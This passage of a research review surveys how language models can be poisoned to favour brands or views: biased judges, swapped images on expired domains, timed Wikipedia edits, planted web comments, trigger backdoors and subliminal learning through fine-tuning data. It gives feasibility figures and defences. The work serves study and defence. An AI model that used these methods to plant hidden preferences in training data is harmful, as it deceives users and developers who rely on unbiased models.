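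A judge may transmit a preference even when the answers it compares have nothing to do with that preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) instructed a judge to love a particular animal and had it choose between lists of numbers written by a neutral model. Training on these choices made the neutral model favour the animal more, and reversing the choices made it favour the animal less. The researchers had selected the lists by comparing the biased judge's probabilities with those of a neutral judge, which isolates the bias but isn't part of normal training.

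Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that step and used the judge's full score. They trained models with GRPO, a widely used method that compares several answers to the same request and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Sanderson and colleagues had described GRPO as essentially safe from poisoned preference data because it can use automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct, instead of human labels. Kim and Choi's results show that this safety depends on where the scores come from. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the trained model picked up the judge's preference for an animal, although it had written only invented words or numbers.

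The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal the model named when asked hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They also found that measuring the judge's scores before training helped predict where a bias would spread, so a developer could screen a judge before using it.

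Using a judge from another model family isn't a complete defence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that only selects which existing preference pairs to keep, and the resulting bias reaches models from unrelated families. Changing the judge also wouldn't do much about bias towards well-known brands, since all three models in Chu and Hou's experiment favoured them.

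## How planted web text reaches a training corpus

People who rate a chatbot's answers or sell labels deliver data straight to the company that trains on it. Text planted on the web reaches a training corpus only if a crawler finds it and it passes the developer's filters, which discard most of what crawlers collect. Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) first demonstrated in practice that an outsider could get material into the large datasets that developers actually use.

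### Links that change after the check

Many image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and copying them raises copyright and privacy problems, so each developer downloads them from the original websites. The download may happen years after the list's makers looked at the pictures, and by then a different picture may be at the same address.

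Website owners have to keep paying for their domain names. When they stop, the name expires, and anyone can buy it and put new files at the old addresses. The captions stay as they were because they are part of the list. Suppose a defunct office-supplies blog once hosted 3,000 pictures with captions such as "a reliable home printer". If Ostrel bought the domain and put photographs of its own printer at those addresses, every later download would pair Ostrel's printer with the word "reliable". (Carlini and colleagues tested cruder aims, such as making a model mistake one object for another.)

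In 2022 the researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets. Expired domains accounted for 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M. Some of these domains were cheap and hosted many images, so $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either dataset, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but even COYO-700M had expired domains on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

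Such an attack reaches only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. Carlini and colleagues measured how many people still did by buying six expired domains from each dataset, returning an error message to every image request, and logging the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images the researchers controlled in a dataset and made few unrelated requests. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

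The researchers also searched for signs that someone had already done this, looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. A speculator had bought the domain and answered every image request with an advertisement. The speculator was presumably after human visitors, but anyone who downloaded CC3M would have received the advertisement as training data. The researchers also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

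### Hashes, and why people leave them off

The remedy is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the code. If the list includes a hash for each image, the download software can calculate the hash of each downloaded image and discard any that don't match.

Six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The option is off by default, and the tool's documentation suggests it to people who want to be "extra safe" but warns that some of the images it rejects are still good.

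Checking downloaded images against their original hashes rejects many harmless ones, because websites often resize or recompress pictures, which changes the hash even though the picture looks the same. Of the 2.9 million CC3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who insisted on a match would therefore lose 62% of the available images to guard against an attack that nobody has yet seen. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's makers kept the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

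Some hashes tolerate small changes to a picture, but an attacker can design an image to fool them. No hash can detect a swap made before the hash was calculated. LAION-400M's makers didn't save the original files, so its hashes were presumably calculated from a later copy.

### Wikipedia on copying day

Text datasets more often start from a stored copy of a website. Later changes to the site don't affect the copy, so an attacker would have to change a page just before it is copied. Wikipedia was a good target because it forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes *snapshots*, which are complete copies of its articles. In 2022 it made them on the 1st and 20th of each month.

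Volunteers often remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. If someone added a sentence praising Ostrel to the article on printers just before it was copied, developers who used that snapshot would train on the sentence even if an editor deleted it ten minutes later.

Copying the English Wikipedia took nearly a day. The software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about half an hour, when it would copy most articles. They made no edits themselves, but used 18 months of past edits to measure how quickly editors undid bad ones. About 32% of the reversals took more than an hour.

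A planted edit fails if it is made after the site is copied, or if an editor removes it before then. The researchers calculated that an edit had a 6.5% chance of avoiding both, averaged across English articles. The figure is cautious because they assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever the exact copying time was uncertain. But it doesn't account for bans and limits on how fast people can edit, which would make a large campaign much harder.

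The 6.5% is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and an attacker targeting a single article could try again at the next snapshot. With 24 independent attempts in a year, the chance of getting into at least one snapshot would be 80%. The real chance would probably be lower, since editors would start to watch an article that someone kept vandalising.

Of the 35 other language editions examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimate for the most exposed edition was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a given article will be copied. Non-English datasets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

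Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit a given article. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave only a fifth as many bad edits in the snapshot. Both remedies would be weaker against someone who used many fake accounts to keep restoring an edit, or who targeted articles that few people watch.

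The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026 it reduced its snapshots to one a month and began replacing the older files with a new format. By the arithmetic above, monthly copying would cut the attacker's chance over a year from 80% to 55%, but security doesn't seem to have been the reason for the change. In the ticket recording the decision, Wikimedia (2026) described the new files as more stable and didn't mention random order or a delay. It is unclear whether the foundation has adopted either.

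The new files come with hashes, as described in Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A developer can use them to confirm that a file arrived intact, but not to tell whether an article already contained planted text when it was copied, because the hash is computed from whatever text the file contains.

Better timing also doesn't help with edits that nobody removes. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) describes a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, which includes Gnauck. The group has made 125 edits to 115 articles, adding sourced material about animal welfare to pages on fast-food chains, politicians and similar subjects. The edits follow Wikipedia's rules, and when the researchers trained small models on them, the models got better at predicting text about animal welfare. As with the Ostrel owners' forum,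 whether this counts as planted favour depends on how open the editors are about their campaign.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. Graf and colleagues looked for a way into the rest of the web and chose public comment sections, where software can post automatically on thousands of sites that the attacker doesn't own. They estimated the chance of success by multiplying three numbers:

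share of crawled pages that enter the corpus with a planted comment = share with a comment section × share of planted comments that survive text extraction × share of those pages that survive filtering

To avoid harming real sites, they worked on pages that Common Crawl had already stored. They replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers, about 38 words long on average, and ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3. After text extraction, filters remove pages that break simple rules about length, symbols and repetition, pages that aren't in English, and pages that a classifier rates as poor quality. Starting from 100,000 crawled pages, the results work out as follows:

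| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the overall result is about 0.13%.

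Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067%, but the first figure is a share of all crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus. Filtering removes most crawled pages, so the poisoned pages could make up much more than 0.13% of what remains. However, a poisoned page still consists mostly of its owner's text, so the poison rate would be far smaller if measured in tokens instead of documents.

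The estimate also assumes that the attacker comments on every page that has a comment section. Common Crawl adds three to five billion pages a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), so the attacker would need at least 100 million comments to cover one month's crawl. For a seller with a smaller budget, a more informative figure is the chance that a single comment gets through, which is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, if the crawler visits the page. A thousand comments on crawled pages would put about 40 poisoned pages into the corpus.

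Even 0.13% may be too high, because many sites make commenting difficult. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and the pages survived filtering at the usual rate, the share would fall to 0.03%, about half of Wikipedia's. But an attacker could register accounts automatically, so the true figure may lie between the two.

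The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had got through, but the revised comments didn't survive significantly more often. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mainly on the rest of the page. Stricter quality standards would therefore not help much against a polite recommendation for Ostrel under a well-written article.

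### Why advertisements don't get in

Buying advertisements on other people's websites is unlikely to get text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty. Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it, but most online advertisements appear only after a visitor's browser runs that code and an automatic auction chooses which one to show.

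Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with one that did. Most slots now contained an advertisement, but 76% of the slots held it in a separate frame, which browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading, so the text extraction tool never received the words. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but all of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code rather than text from advertisers.

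The researchers left out sponsored articles and other promotions that a site's owner publishes as part of the page. A crawler treats these as ordinary text, so they can enter the training corpus, even though the advertisements that readers recognise most easily stay out. This includes paid articles that look like journalism.

### Why opinions survive rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This could remove planted text, so Graf and colleagues tested it on pages that had already passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked how much of the poison was left.

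| What the attacker planted | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger phrase for unsafe answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition of earlier text | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing is meant to change the wording of a text but keep its meaning, so it usually destroys a backdoor's trigger. But a claim that Ostrel printers jam less than Venning printers means the same thing in other words, so the paraphrasing model is unlikely to remove it. The model may even turn a clumsy comment into something that reads like an encyclopedia. Paraphrasing the whole corpus would reduce the 0.13% only to about 0.09%.

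### What crawlers have collected in practice

The estimate for comments has important gaps. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on private copies of websites, so they don't know how many comments real spam filters and moderators would stop. They also used only one developer's filters, and the crawlers of large AI companies may behave differently from Common Crawl.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from live websites. It covers tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, while Poison Fountain supplies text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found eight public addresses where such tools were said to be running. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different pages of the tools' output from three of these addresses and none from the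 other five, for various reasons. For example, one site blocked AI crawlers, and another had no record in the archive.

One Nepenthes page, captured in 2025, also turned up in FineWeb, a public training corpus. The page is nonsense about baseball that was "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", but FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. The crawl it came from held 34 captures of the maze. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filters, about 3% of such pages passed, so about one of the 34 should have survived, and they found one. A single page is a small test, but it suggests that this way of estimating survival is reasonable.

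How much text survived depended heavily on the filters. One developer's filters kept 0.1% of the text from Poison Fountain, another's kept 13.0% and a third's kept 50.8%. Graf and colleagues' 5.5% could therefore be far too high or too low for any other corpus. When filters did remove bad text, they removed it because of its format. In one test, removing the punctuation at the end of paragraphs cut the survival rate of generated nonsense from 92% to 16%. About two thirds of the code from Poison Fountain contained errors, yet it passed a widely used code filter 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code.

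None of this material promoted a company, and its makers wanted to spoil training data or waste crawlers' time. But the result for code suggests that most filters would also miss fluent, biased text.

Governments can get their views into training data without any of these methods, by publishing a lot of free text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, documented state-coordinated media in open training corpora. Such material can be a large share of the text in languages with little online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Graf and colleagues warn that languages with little online text would also be easier for a comment campaign to saturate.

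### Remedies for crawlers and websites

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers either remove comments before training or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. Removing them would be the most reliable defence, but it would also discard a lot of honest opinion, such as complaints from real printer owners. Without comments, a model would learn more of its views from manufacturers and paid reviewers.

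Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different months and flag newly added comments. The comparison would catch a sudden campaign on old articles, but it would also flag honest new comments, so it would work best together with other signs, such as the same claim appearing on hundreds of unrelated sites.

Websites can require accounts, limit how fast people post and look for repetitive comments. A few software makers could do much of this for them, since WordPress alone runs on 85% of the pages with comment sections. Site owners already have a reason to act against spam because it annoys their readers, but they have less reason to remove a friendly, relevant comment that recommends a product such as a printer.

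Web pages in general have no trusted original to compare with and no editor who checks every change. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust information only if it appears on many websites. This would stop someone who controlled a single domain, but it could help a company that had paid many sites to publish the same praise.

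## Brand preferences planted in pre-training

A planted comment that gets past the filters is only a few dozen tokens among billions, but pre-training on it adjusts the model so that those words become slightly more probable. After many sentences such as "Ostrel printers jam less often than Venning printers", the model becomes more likely to name Ostrel as the better brand in similar sentences. Two research teams have measured this effect by training language models from scratch, with and without planted comparisons, and neither used a trigger.

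### A hundred comparisons in one model

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens. It favoured one side in 50 comparisons of products, such as Netflix over Amazon Prime Video, and in 50 comparisons of facts, where the favoured answer was always wrong (for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest). Zhang and colleagues chose the favoured product in each pair at random, so the models' existing leanings should roughly cancel out across the 50 pairs.

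GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison, 40 for the poisoned documents and 10 for testing. Each poisoned document was a short chat in which a user asked which product was better and an assistant named the favoured one. An outsider wouldn't know how a developer formats its chats, so the researchers formatted the poisoned chats like those of five existing models and used a sixth format to fine-tune their own models.

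After this fine-tuning and further training on preference pairs with DPO, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues call this a "consistent bias" but give no exact figures, only a chart of the gains with a scale that ends at 25 percentage points.

They also didn't measure the preference before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of it fine-tuning removed. They print only a few sample answers from before fine-tuning. One, from the 7-billion-parameter model, describes Epson's printers as capable but recommends HP's for high-volume printing. One of the model's answers from after fine-tuning describes Texas as slightly smaller than California and gives false areas for both states.

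### One pair of companies at a time

Graf and colleagues measured the preference both before and after fine-tuning. They borrowed three of the product comparisons (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna) and planted each one in separate models. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which comes to 52 billion tokens for the largest. This table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the clean model's score, averaged over the three pairs:

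| Model size | 0.001% poison: before fine-tuning | After | 0.01% poison: before | After | 0.1% poison: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

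At the highest poison rate, the largest model preferred the planted company 71.5% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Fine-tuning therefore removed about 86% of the gap between the two models, although nothing in it was designed to do so. In the smallest model, it removed only about 60%.

Increasing the poison tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, made almost no difference to the largest model. This may be because each model's poison consisted of just 40 short texts. To fill 52 million tokens, each text had to appear about 26,000 times, and the model probably learned little from the later repeats.

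The small gains that remained after fine-tuning could be partly luck. Each average rests on 60 test questions, so one question can move it by up to 1.7 points, and Graf and colleagues give no margins of error. Confirming a gain of 2.6 points would take roughly 3,000 independent questions per model. All 15 gains after fine-tuning are positive, which suggests that some of the effect survived, but the three gains in each row share the same clean model as a baseline. If that model happened to score low, all three would be too large.

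The poisoned text in the table imitated a chat, with user and assistant labels that a filter could easily catch. The researchers also tried similar text without the labels, which looks more like a real comment. Before fine-tuning, it worked about as well, adding 18.2 points in the largest model. After fine-tuning, the largest model showed no measurable effect (−0.3 points), but the smallest kept a gain of 9.0 points.

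### Why the two results differ

Both teams found that planted text can shift a model's preferences. They differ on whether the shift is still large enough to matter once the model has become an assistant, and their experiments differed in many ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 7 billion parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Comparisons planted in each model | 100 | 1 |
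| Poison per comparison, at a 0.1% rate | About 1 million tokens | 52 million tokens in the largest model |
| Chat formats in the poison | Five | One or none |
| Fine-tuning data | OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF | Safety and chat parts of Dolci |
| DPO after fine-tuning | Yes | No |
| Product questions in the test | 500 | 60 |

(The figure of 1 million tokens assumes that the hundred comparisons shared the poison equally.)

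Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept less of the planted preference, so by that trend a model with 7 billion parameters should have kept almost none. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size. The number of targets doesn't explain the difference either, since Graf and colleagues used about 50 times as much poison for each comparison in their largest model and still found less of the preference afterwards.

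The variety of the poison is a better candidate explanation. Zhang and colleagues' models saw 4,000 different questions in five chat formats, which probably made them more likely to learn a habit that would carry over to a new format. Graf and colleagues tested each model in the poison's own format before fine-tuning and in a new chat format afterwards. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from the change of format, and the preference might still appear in the old one. Asking the fine-tuned models the original questions would have tested this, but Graf and colleagues don't report doing so.

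The fine-tuning data could matter too. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, while Dolci is a newer collection made for the open model Olmo 3. The obvious test would be to fine-tune the same poisoned model on each, but nobody has done this.

Fine-tuning doesn't generally erase brand preferences. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then recommend one and pick a favourite. In 26 categories, the models' most common pick differed from the brand they most often named. For running shoes, they most often named Nike but picked Brooks.

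To find out where these preferences came from, Parikh tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The preferences were partly there after pre-training. One model usually completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with "Firefox", but a sentence about a well-known browser with "Chrome". Fine-tuning changed the preferences little. When choosing between their usual pick and the most famous brand, the three models chose the usual pick 54% to 63% of the time after pre-training and 52% to 58% after fine-tuning. These preferences presumably come from a lot of varied text, rather than from 40 sentences repeated thousands of times.

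DPO then moved the models' choices by 11 to 24 points towards the usual pick, although the preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh suspects that the AI judges that rated the answers passed on their own preferences. If so, Graf and colleagues stopped just before the stage that can change brand recommendations most. Later training might have removed the remaining preference for Citroen, or strengthened it if the judge also favoured Citroen.

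Neither team tested questions that name no company, such as "Which printer should I buy?" Customers are more likely to ask these, and they probably matter most to a seller. All the test questions named both companies, and the scored answers said that one was better than the other. A model could prefer Ostrel to Venning in a direct comparison and still recommend a third company, or never mention Ostrel.

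### Larger tests, without brands

Nobody seems to have repeated these brand experiments on a much larger model, but there are related tests. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens to see whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well, while another model got documents in which they behaved badly. The researchers then described situations and asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action.

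An ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time before fine-tuning. Training on documents about good behaviour cut this to 9%, and training on documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%. After fine-tuning and DPO, the model trained on documents about good behaviour chose the bad action 9% of the time in one version of the test, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one.

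This is fairly strong evidence that text without a trigger can have a lasting effect at this size. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned on Dolci, so that data doesn't automatically erase what a model learned earlier. But they used ten times the highest poison rate in the brand studies, and their documents were far more varied, with thousands for each situation. Their fine-tuning also encouraged good behaviour, so it reinforced the effect of one set of documents and opposed the effect of the other. Fine-tuning would probably neither strengthen nor weaken a preference for Ostrel, because ordinary fine-tuning data contains very little about printers.

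Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit when they added the good documents only during the last tenth of training. This suggests that text added late in training may have a disproportionate effect, which could also matter when developers update a finished model by continuing its pre-training on new text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) notes that such updates are increasingly common and that it was unclear whether repeated misinformation in them could overwrite facts a model had already learned. An outsider can't choose when a model will be trained on a comment, but a comment posted this year is more likely to be in an update than in the original corpus.

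In the most recent evidence on model size, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a triggered behaviour survived the full training process and was stronger in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size for brands, so it would be unwise to assume that a commercial model is safe from planted preferences just because it is big.

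### Whether a fixed number of documents is enough

Poison rates may be a misleading way to compare models of different sizes, because developers train larger models on more text. At a fixed rate, an attacker would have to write more poisoned documents for a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models require more poison. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger appeared.

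The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

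There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 250 documents to brands, although people have often repeated it as though it applied to any kind of poisoning. The trigger was an odd string that ordinary text doesn't contain, so clean text taught the model nothing about what should follow it. The 250 documents were still the only evidence about the trigger, however much the corpus grew. Other people write about brands, so a model also learns about them from clean text.

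Suppose a corpus of 52 billion tokens contains 5,000 honest documents comparing Ostrel with Venning. If 250 planted documents were added, they would make up about 5% of the documents on the subject. If honest comparisons were equally common in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, there would be about 1.4 million of them, and 250 planted documents would make up less than 0.02% of the documents on the subject.

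The amount of poison needed also depends on the planted behaviour. Gibberish is easy to learn, and Zhang and colleagues found that a poison rate that reliably produced it was too low to teach their models to answer harmful requests coherently. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and whether their backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning.

They did run a small test of this with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Training on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers cut the attack's success to nearly zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. But this training corrected the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. To do the same for Ostrel, a developer would have to know that someone had planted a preference for it.

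Graf and colleagues' results suggest that the number of planted tokens may still matter more than their share, at least before fine-tuning. Their training runs include several pairs with similar amounts of poison but very different amounts of clean text:

| Model size | Training text | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Gain before fine-tuning | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion tokens | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
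| 709 million | 28 billion tokens | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 150 million | 6 billion tokens | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion tokens | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion tokens | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 28 billion tokens | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

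In the first pair, the larger model was trained on about eleven times as much text and showed a slightly larger gain from nearly the same amount of poison. The second pair shows some dilution, and the third very little. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset the extra clean text.

I wouldn't rely much on this comparison, because Graf and colleagues didn't design their experiment to test it and the corpora differ in size by a factor of at most 20. After fine-tuning, the larger model in each pair kept a much smaller gain, so the same amount of poison didn't have the same effect on the finished assistants.

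### How many comments it would take

The comments that Graf and colleagues planted average about 50 tokens. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a poison rate of 0.001% means 520,000 tokens, or about 10,400 such comments. Only about 4% of comments on crawled pages reach the finished corpus, by the estimate in the previous section, so someone would have to post about 260,000. The same calculation for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is closer to what large developers use, gives very different numbers:

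| Training text | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Comments in the corpus | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion tokens | 0.001% | 520,000 | 10,400 | 260,000 |
| 52 billion tokens | 0.1% | 52 million | 1 million | 26 million |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.001% | 150 million | 3 million | 75 million |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.1% | 15 billion | 300 million | 7.5 billion |

A printer company could not feasibly post 7.5 billion comments, because it would have to comment on every page with a comment section in roughly four to six years of Common Crawl's monthly collections. Even 75 million comments would require a huge campaign that would be hard to hide.

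However, if the number of poisoned tokens matters rather than their rate, 10,400 comments in the corpus might be enough for any model. The seller would then still need to post only 260,000 comments, compared with the 75 million needed to keep the rate at 0.001%. A small firm could perhaps post that many with automated accounts, if they got past the sites' spam filters. Whether the number or the rate matters depends on how a preference without a trigger behaves as the corpus grows from 52 billion tokens to 15 trillion, and no published experiment covers that range.

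The answer may also depend on how well known the brand is. Boeing and Airbus appear in a great deal of honest text, and the amount grows with the corpus. A printer maker that started last year might appear in almost none, so invented praise could be nearly all that a model reads about it. In that respect its name would resemble Souly and colleagues' trigger, and a fixed number of comments might be enough to influence what the model says about the company. But the comments would probably teach the model to praise the new printer when someone asks about it by name, which is easier than getting the model to recommend it to someone who has never heard of it.

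## Training examples that pass on a preference without naming it

Influencing a model may take hundreds of thousands of comments in pre-training, but a few dozen examples can be enough in fine-tuning. Many developers download fine-tuning datasets from public sites, where anyone can upload one. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists one collection of worked reasoning examples with 76,000 downloads a month. In early attacks on such data, the examples named the target entity. Since 2025, researchers have shown that examples can also pass on a preference for something they never mention.

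### Examples that name the target

Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, tested a form of product placement they called AutoPoison. They took 52,000 requests with answers that GPT-4 had written, and replaced 1% to 10% of the answers with ones that mentioned McDonald's. A language model also wrote the replacements, so they were fluent and still answered the request. Models fine-tuned on this data mentioned McDonald's more often in reply to new requests, and the effect grew as more answers were replaced. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo.

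An invented brand, Snake Emporium, affected the model more than McDonald's did. The models' writing was about as fluent as before, but a chatbot that keeps bringing up hamburgers would soon attract attention, as would the assistant that praised Coca Cola in almost every answer.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, limited the bias to one subject. They wanted a model to answer questions about Joe Biden, for example, as if the user had also asked it to be subtly negative about him. They replaced 520 of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open assistant with 7 billion parameters, which is a poison rate of 1%. They trained a separate model for each subject and each direction:

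| Subject | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, poisoned | Positive answers, clean model | Positive answers, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 82% | 97% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 35.5% | 73% |

For Biden, 52 poisoned examples made 40% of the answers negative, and 26 examples made 26% negative. As a control, the researchers added similar questions with ordinary answers, which hardly changed the opinions in the model's answers. They suspect OpenAI was the easiest target for criticism because it was fairly new, so the pre-training data contained less about it. That fits the result for Snake Emporium, and the same probably applies to a new printer maker.

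Praise could increase less because the clean model already spoke well of Biden and OpenAI. This would also limit what a seller could gain from making a chatbot more complimentary, since a chatbot can be polite about Ostrel and still recommend Venning.

Newer models are vulnerable too. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. It added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make the models insert a chosen year, animal, place or name into one kind of writing, such as poems. In the most effective of 16 set-ups, 11 of the 12 models inserted the target in more than 70% of outputs. The average over all set-ups was 38.8%, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect without testing them first. The target appeared in under 0.5% of other outputs on average, and standard test scores changed by about one percentage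 point.

Poisoned examples can be about a different subject from the one the attacker wants to influence. Chaudhari and colleagues altered only the reasoning in examples on subjects such as organic chemistry, leaving the questions and final answers correct. Models trained on these examples gave biased recommendations about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time across the aims tested. The models' scores on mathematics and science tests also rose, which would encourage developers to use the data.

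### A preference passed on through numbers

A search for "McDonald's" would find AutoPoison's examples, but no such search works against *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in July 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, they instructed one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to produce lists of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. The student never received the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named owls more often than before the fine-tuning.

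Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. For each animal they collected 10,000 replies, discarding any that contained anything besides three-digit numbers and separators. They then asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. Wolves were mentioned in 8.9% of answers at baseline, and in 50.4% after the student was trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves.

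The result depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. Qwen's usual one tells the model that it is Qwen. This table shows the highest rate of wolf answers for different combinations of prompts:

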